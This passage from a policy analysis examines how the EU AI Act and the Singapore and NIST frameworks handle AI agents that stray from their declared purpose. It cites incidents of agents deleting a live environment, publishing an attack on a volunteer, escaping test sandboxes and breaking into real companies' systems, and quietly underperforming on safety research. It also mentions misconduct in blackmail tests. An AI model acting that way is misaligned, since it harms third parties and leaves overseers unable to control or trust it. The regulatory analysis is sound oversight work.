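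Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the wording of the high-risk requirements. They argue that Article 15 treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, which leaves changes in an agent's objectives "largely out of scope". In their view, Article 9 misses harms from unanticipated emergent behaviour because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

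This is hard to reconcile with the position of Nannini and colleagues, since undetected drift can't breach Article 15 if changing objectives fall outside its scope. The text gives some support to the stricter reading, under which such drift is a breach. A recital that Gardhouse and colleagues quote describes robustness as resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behavior", including in unexpected situations. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to detect "unexpected performance", and a ranking nobody requested surely qualifies. Article 9's limit wouldn't exclude the risk of unrequested rankings, because a provider can make them less likely through design, for example by blocking tables that score named people.

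Gardhouse and colleagues mostly analyse agents that are high-risk and also run on a systemic-risk model, the agents the Act regulates most heavily. Their criticisms and the strict reading both concern those agents. The wholesaler's assistant is outside the high-risk rules, so a court's choice of reading doesn't affect the applicant.

### Four incidents

Real incidents test these concepts better than an invented vacancy does. Tech Policy Press, Soares and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, report the main facts of the following four:

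| Incident | Assigned task | What happened | Main duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Coding work | The agent deleted a live environment, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service | Probably none specific to the deletion |
| An agent using OpenClaw, February 2026 | Contributing to a software project | After a volunteer rejected its contribution, the agent wrote and published an attack on him or her | Probably none on whoever ran it, if that was a private person |
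| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | A test in a closed environment | The agent got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models | Reducing systemic risk, if the duty covers testing |
| Google's Gemini, disclosed September 2026 | A cybersecurity test | The model entered the systems of three real companies | Reducing systemic risk, if the duty covers testing |

Nobody misused Kiro in the legal sense, since a coding agent is meant to write and change software. Coding isn't one of the high-risk uses either. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent managing critical infrastructure can be high-risk, and parts of a large cloud service might count as critical infrastructure. But even if Kiro were high-risk, the outage might not have been a reportable incident on that ground, because Article 3(49) requires a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure and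 this outage ended after 13 hours. Separate EU cybersecurity law may apply to essential services. Enforced permissions that kept the agent out of the live environment would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent was trying to do.

The OpenClaw incident most resembles the vacancy case, because the agent did something harmful that apparently was not part of its job. Article 3(4)'s definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. If the agent belonged to a hobbyist, the injured volunteer would have to rely on ordinary law, such as defamation law.

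Gemini apparently treated the three companies as part of the exercise, so the incident looks more like a mistake about the task's scope than a new goal. Again, no tester misused the model, and no one had modified it or changed its purpose. It had been told to attack something, and the harm came from its mistake about the target. Anthropic had disclosed a similar case in July, in which its models entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

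The break-in at Hugging Face happened before the AI Office could enforce the duties on models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the start date for enforcement as 2 August 2026. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public.

### Models that are not yet on the market

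The systemic-risk duties seem to fit the incidents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which involved both loss of control and cyber offence. But all three happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

The lawyers whom Constantin cites think the law does not cover the testing of unreleased models, and their argument rests on two definitions. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the category of general-purpose models. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who both develops a model and places it on the market. On this reading, a company testing an unreleased model is not yet its provider.

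The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. Article 55 supports this by requiring providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Developers must also notify the AI Office when they expect a model still in training to reach the systemic-risk threshold, which would make little sense if their duties began only on release. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu exempts models used for "purely internal processes" if people's rights are not affected, but this would hardly cover an agent inside another company's systems.

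The texts can be partly reconciled. If a company later sells the model in the EU, its duties could extend back to the development phase. If the escaped agent ran on a model already on the market, the exclusion for research doesn't apply. The difficult case is a model that never reaches the market, perhaps because its developer considers it too unreliable to sell. On the narrow reading, these duties would never apply to that model, even if it broke into someone's systems during a test. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted that result, but the exclusion in Article 3(63) is plainly worded, and a court might apply it as written.

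The Commission has already acted on the wider reading at least once. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. OpenAI could only have breached the reporting duty if it applied during the test.

Its main tool so far has been the request for information. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. One question is whether the companies test their models in environments the models can't break out of. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission followed up in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what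 the companies had since changed, as well as about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model, demand corrective measures and restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of these powers requires proof that someone misused or modified the model.

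But the Commission still asks companies to describe their own conduct. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check such claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Until it can, the Commission has to rely on a company's account of its safety measures, much as a national authority relies on a provider's statement of purpose.

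Restricting sales may also do little about incidents in testing, since a regulator can't recall a model that nobody has bought. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can reply that it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He wants regulators to spell out what they could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

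## What regulators could require besides a declaration

In the vacancy case, nobody had to check whether the document assistant might rank applicants, because its provider had excluded hiring. Regulators could close that gap with requirements that apply whatever purpose a company states. They could demand proof that an agent is running its declared configuration, require tests of long sequences of actions, or require that agents be designed to follow the law. They could also allow general agents only in narrow settings. Each requirement would help with some of a declaration's four jobs, which are placing an agent in a legal class, deciding what to test, assigning responsibility and keeping conduct within bounds.

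### Records of the running configuration

An accurate description of an agent's tools and memory can be out of date within a week. Nannini and colleagues want providers to save versioned snapshots of an agent's state at set intervals, including its tool list, memory and current policies. The provider would also keep comparing the agent's behaviour with the results of the first conformity assessment. If the difference passed a set threshold, the provider would have to reassess the agent, and its staff would follow a written procedure to decide whether the change was a substantial modification.

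If the wholesaler's IT department gave the invoice agent a terminal on Thursday and money disappeared on Friday, snapshots from before and after the change would differ by one tool. Such records help most with assigning responsibility. They can also keep the agent's legal class up to date, since a new connection to a folder of job applications is a reason to ask whether the agent's use has changed. Nannini and colleagues want a similar record of human approvals, showing what the agent proposed, whom the system notified, what that person decided and why. Without it, a provider that can prove it designed an approval step still can't prove that anyone used it.

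Choosing the threshold is harder than keeping the records, as some invented figures show. In release tests, the invoice agent guessed at an unknown vendor 5% of the time instead of asking. Each week the provider now checks 200 such invoices from all its customers, so it expects about ten guesses. It wants to notice if the true rate doubles:

| Guesses per week that trigger a reassessment | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of noticing a doubled rate in any one week |
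|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | About four a year | About 90% |
| 20 or more | About one in seven years | Slightly over 50% |

A provider that must pay for a new assessment after every alarm will prefer the higher threshold and would probably still notice the doubled rate within three weeks. Rare failures are a bigger problem, because if the agent pays a fraudster once in 1,000 invoices, a weekly sample of 200 will usually contain no case.

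From December 2027, the AI Act will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a system, and to update the assessment if relevant elements change, as Uuk reports. Snapshots would help them notice such changes, but the duty doesn't cover the wholesaler's assistant as long as its purpose remains outside the high-risk class.

A snapshot of the invoice agent's memory is cheap to store, but keeping it may put privacy at risk because it contains vendors' emails and bank details. If a provider deletes the snapshot after a fixed period, as the Spanish data protection authority advises, the provider may be unable to reconstruct what the agent's memory contained on the day of a disputed payment. Regulators would have to decide how long a provider may keep a snapshot and who may open it.

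Even perfect records would not reveal the goal an agent actually pursues. In Anthropic's experiments with safety training, snapshots of the agent's role, instructions and tools would have been identical before and after its conduct improved. If the snapshots included the model's version, an inspector could tell that the model had changed, but not what the new model was inclined to do.

The records make better experiments possible. A tester can give the same invoice to two copies of the agent, one with its memory from the day of release and one with today's memory. If only the copy with today's memory guesses the vendor, and does so repeatedly, the memory is probably responsible. The tester still has to find out whether that copy is trying to empty the queue or copying old mistakes.

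### Who checks the records

Most developers publish little that an outsider could check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agent products in use. According to Nannini and colleagues, it reports that fewer than 20% of developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10% report outside safety evaluations. Some developers that report no outside evaluations may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private, but a regulator that sees only what companies volunteer can't distinguish them from companies that tested nothing.

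In November 2026, groups including The Future Society and Pour Demain addressed an open letter to the European Council on verifying providers' claims. Uuk reports that they also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Their demands concern the most advanced models. Checking which permissions a wholesaler has given its invoice agent would be a separate task, and regulators would have far more companies to inspect.

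AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission may interview companies' staff during investigations. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна* that the office has also hired outside researchers, some of them from METR, a Californian non-profit. OpenAI's researchers had brought in METR to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. If regulators and companies draw on the same few experts, regulators will need rules on conflicts of interest as well as more money. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily supply the expertise and investment needed to supervise agents.

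Inspectors would have to take less on trust if the system that enforces an agent's limits also recorded the agent's actions. Singapore's IMDA describes a payroll agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3 that works this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorisation listing the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total payment. Protected hardware checks every action against the authorisation, blocks anything outside it and writes a tamper-proof log. The signed authorisation is both a declaration and an enforced permission. This suits payroll, where the director can list the permitted actions in advance, but nobody could write such a list for an assistant that answers any request.

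### Tests of whole sequences

Faroldi wants the next version of the EU's Code of Practice to require or encourage internal audits of whether an agent's objectives drift during use, and adversarial tests of whole action sequences, since filters that check single steps can miss a harmful sequence. He also proposes that the technical standards include a separate track for agents, which would use his measure of constraint violations alongside or instead of the assessment based on intended purpose.

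For the document assistant, a tester could simulate the two weeks of the vacancy with a mailbox, 200 applications and the personnel manager's actual request. The tester would then search everything the assistant wrote for a few forbidden outcomes, such as a ranking of applicants or an invitation that nobody authorised. To check for drift, the tester could insert the same problem, such as an application without a licence number, on the first, fifth and tenth days and compare the assistant's responses with those of a fresh copy.

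Such a duty would mainly help regulators decide what to test. A provider could no longer derive all its tests from the purpose it chose to state. The results could also affect the agent's legal class if lawmakers decided that an assistant that regularly ranks job applicants should count as a hiring system. Because tests alone don't restrain an agent, an authority could require the provider to fix the problems they reveal before releasing it.

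Long tests are expensive. To be 95% confident that the assistant produces a ranking in fewer than one in 1,000 vacancies, the provider would need to run about 3,000 simulated vacancies without it producing a ranking. At a hypothetical €20 each, the test would cost €60,000, and the provider would have to pay again whenever it changed the model. A large software company could afford this more easily than the small developers that ACT represents.

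A more basic difficulty is that nobody yet has good methods for such tests. Nannini and colleagues report that there are almost no validated ways to evaluate groups of interacting agents, whose tools and behaviour vary from run to run. Researchers often grade the results with language models, which have known biases as graders. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute obtained opposite results for the same two models, which shows the risk of setting a single pass mark in law. For now, it would be safer to require providers to run the tests, keep the recordings and let an authority repeat the tests in the same simulated environment.

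Testing after release is less artificial than testing before it, but the methods are no more mature. In a March 2026 report based on three workshops and a literature review, the US standards agency recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems in use, including field studies and incident monitoring (NIST 2026). Faroldi asks the AI Office to commission an independent study of whether Article 9's risk management duties can work for agents already on sale.

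In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such tests wouldn't replace the simulated vacancy, because they don't cover the wholesaler's own set-up.

### Agents that follow the law

For agents too general to test in this way, Faroldi looks to how the law treats people. Lawmakers prohibit embezzlement and expect an accountant to understand the prohibition and answer for breaking it. They don't require anyone to state her intended purpose or list her foreseeable misuses.

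Faroldi argues that this works because people can change their behaviour in response to reasons, are too unpredictable for any finite set of physical barriers to control, and have minds that others can't reliably see into. In his view, sufficiently general agents share all three features. But he says they have the first "by construction if properly designed", which makes it a goal for engineers rather than an established feature of the agents companies now sell.

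Faroldi's design comes from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025). As he describes it, the agent would treat a legal rule as a reason for acting, not as a penalty to weigh against a gain. An agent that only weighed penalties against gains would ignore a privacy rule whenever the time saved was worth more than the likely fine. To avoid this, Faroldi thinks developers must separate information about what is right from information about what earns a reward during training, so that the agent doesn't learn the first as part of the second. He concedes that this is technically demanding.

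This approach could help in the vacancy case. Whatever purpose its provider had declared, an assistant that followed the law should recognise that ranking applicants raises questions of discrimination and data protection, and check with the recruiters before producing a table. Law-following would help keep conduct within bounds, including in sequences of actions that no tester had thought of. Faroldi would also use such norms to decide which general agents companies may deploy.

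Imposing duties on an agent does little to assign responsibility, since an agent can't pay compensation. Faroldi wants the Commission to study mandatory insurance, liability for developers when nobody else can pay, and compensation schemes for particular sectors. A person or company would still be responsible for the damage.

Legal rules also need interpretation, and an agent may interpret them too cautiously. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar problem in safety research, where its work was poor because ethical doubts led it to do less without telling the user. If an agent openly refuses the accounts manager's request, she can correct a misunderstanding, but if it quietly leaves out half the invoices because it suspects a tax offence, she may not find out until suppliers complain. Any duty to follow the law would therefore need to come with a duty to refuse openly.

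Regulators would also have trouble verifying that an agent had accepted a legal norm because, according to Faroldi, observation alone can't reliably distinguish acceptance from mere compliance. He uses this to argue for governing agents by norms, but it is also an argument against certifying agents as law-following. For example, a certificate based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results in the blackmail tests would not have revealed its misconduct in unfamiliar situations.

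Courts don't demand sincerity from people, and a driver who stops at red lights only because she fears a fine is still obeying the law. But she will still fear fines after her driving test, whereas nobody knows what, if anything, will keep an agent compliant outside its own tests. A regulator could settle for the more modest claim that the agent obeyed the law in many situations its developer hadn't used in training, and still require enforced permissions. Law-following would then add to the other protections without replacing them.

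### Keeping general agents in narrow settings

Faroldi also sets out a cautious alternative, which is to restrict agents to settings narrow enough for product-style risk assessment. His examples are a coding agent that works only in a sealed development environment and a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol. The model can be as general as before, but the company gives it a bounded task. A declaration is then more useful for all four jobs because it describes a setting inspectors can examine.

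Some companies already do this voluntarily. In a case study published by IMDA, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm an error could cause, whether anyone could undo the error, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, mainly password resets and similar jobs. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says that even with these restrictions, the agent replaced an older system and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

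However, Dayos's agent also reads each request and judges how urgent and complex it is. If it mistook a security change for a password reset, the company would be protected only if the agent had no permission to make security changes.

Confinement would be a greater burden for buyers of general assistants, who want one product for many tasks. They might replace that product with several narrow agents, as IMDA recommends for OpenClaw, the open-source platform whose agent published an attack on a volunteer. But IMDA also warns that interacting agents can behave in ways nobody could predict by testing each one separately. A regulator would therefore have to assess the agents together, much as the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked systems as one.

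Confinement also works better for actions than for words. The wholesaler can stop the assistant from sending invitations, but any assistant allowed to write a daily report can put a ranking in it. Even if tables were blocked, it could still mention the best applicants first. Guarding against this kind of harm, even with a narrow agent, requires testing what it writes and making sure recruiters know what it isn't supposed to do.

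### What Singapore and the United States have chosen

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the country's framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records. The latest text found, version 1.5, dates from 20 May, with an update on 5 June, and takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies. In the United States, the standards agency launched its programme on 17 February. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three aims, which are standards led by industry, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on their security and identity. Both governments offer guidance, not binding rules, but they emphasise different things:

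| Basis | Singapore's framework | NIST's work on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | A starting point for deciding whether an agent suits the task and how serious an error would be | No central role; the operator's intended task scope matters when something goes wrong |
| Permissions | The preferred safeguard, enforced outside the model where possible | The main subject, through agents' identities and access rights |
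| Observed behaviour | Tests, monitoring and reviews after changes | Security evaluations, and a definition of incidents based on what an agent did |

IMDA advises companies to block a tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it, and to build human approval into the system because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Where a limit is less reliable, it recommends more monitoring or human review. It also proposes tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they approve them, since reviewers who almost never reject proposals, or approve them within seconds, may have stopped reading them. Companies should decide in advance which changes trigger a review, since a small change to one agent can affect others connected to it.

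In January 2026, before launching the American programme, NIST began by asking companies and researchers about security threats to agents. Its announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, included among these threats models that "pursue misaligned objectives" even when nobody attacks them. NIST's most detailed guidance so far is a set of ten principles on permissions from October 2026. They call for giving each agent its own identity and only minimal, temporary access, and for keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten.

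The same month, the agency and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Deployers can also use these practices, which come closer than Singapore's framework to defining when an agent has departed from its declared configuration. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight.

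An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. If an attacker uses a PDF to make the invoice agent replace a vendor's bank details, that is an ordinary security incident. If the agent reorganises the whole vendor list when asked to correct one address, that could be a control incident, and nobody would have to prove that a person misused or modified the agent.

The document assistant's ranking is less clear. Nobody instructed the assistant to produce it, but the wholesaler, as the operator, had never told it not to evaluate applicants. That exclusion appeared only in the provider's materials. An investigator would have to argue that "help fill the vacancy by drafting, answering and filing" implicitly ruled out everything else. If the wholesaler had stated the exclusion, the investigator could just compare that limit with the report.
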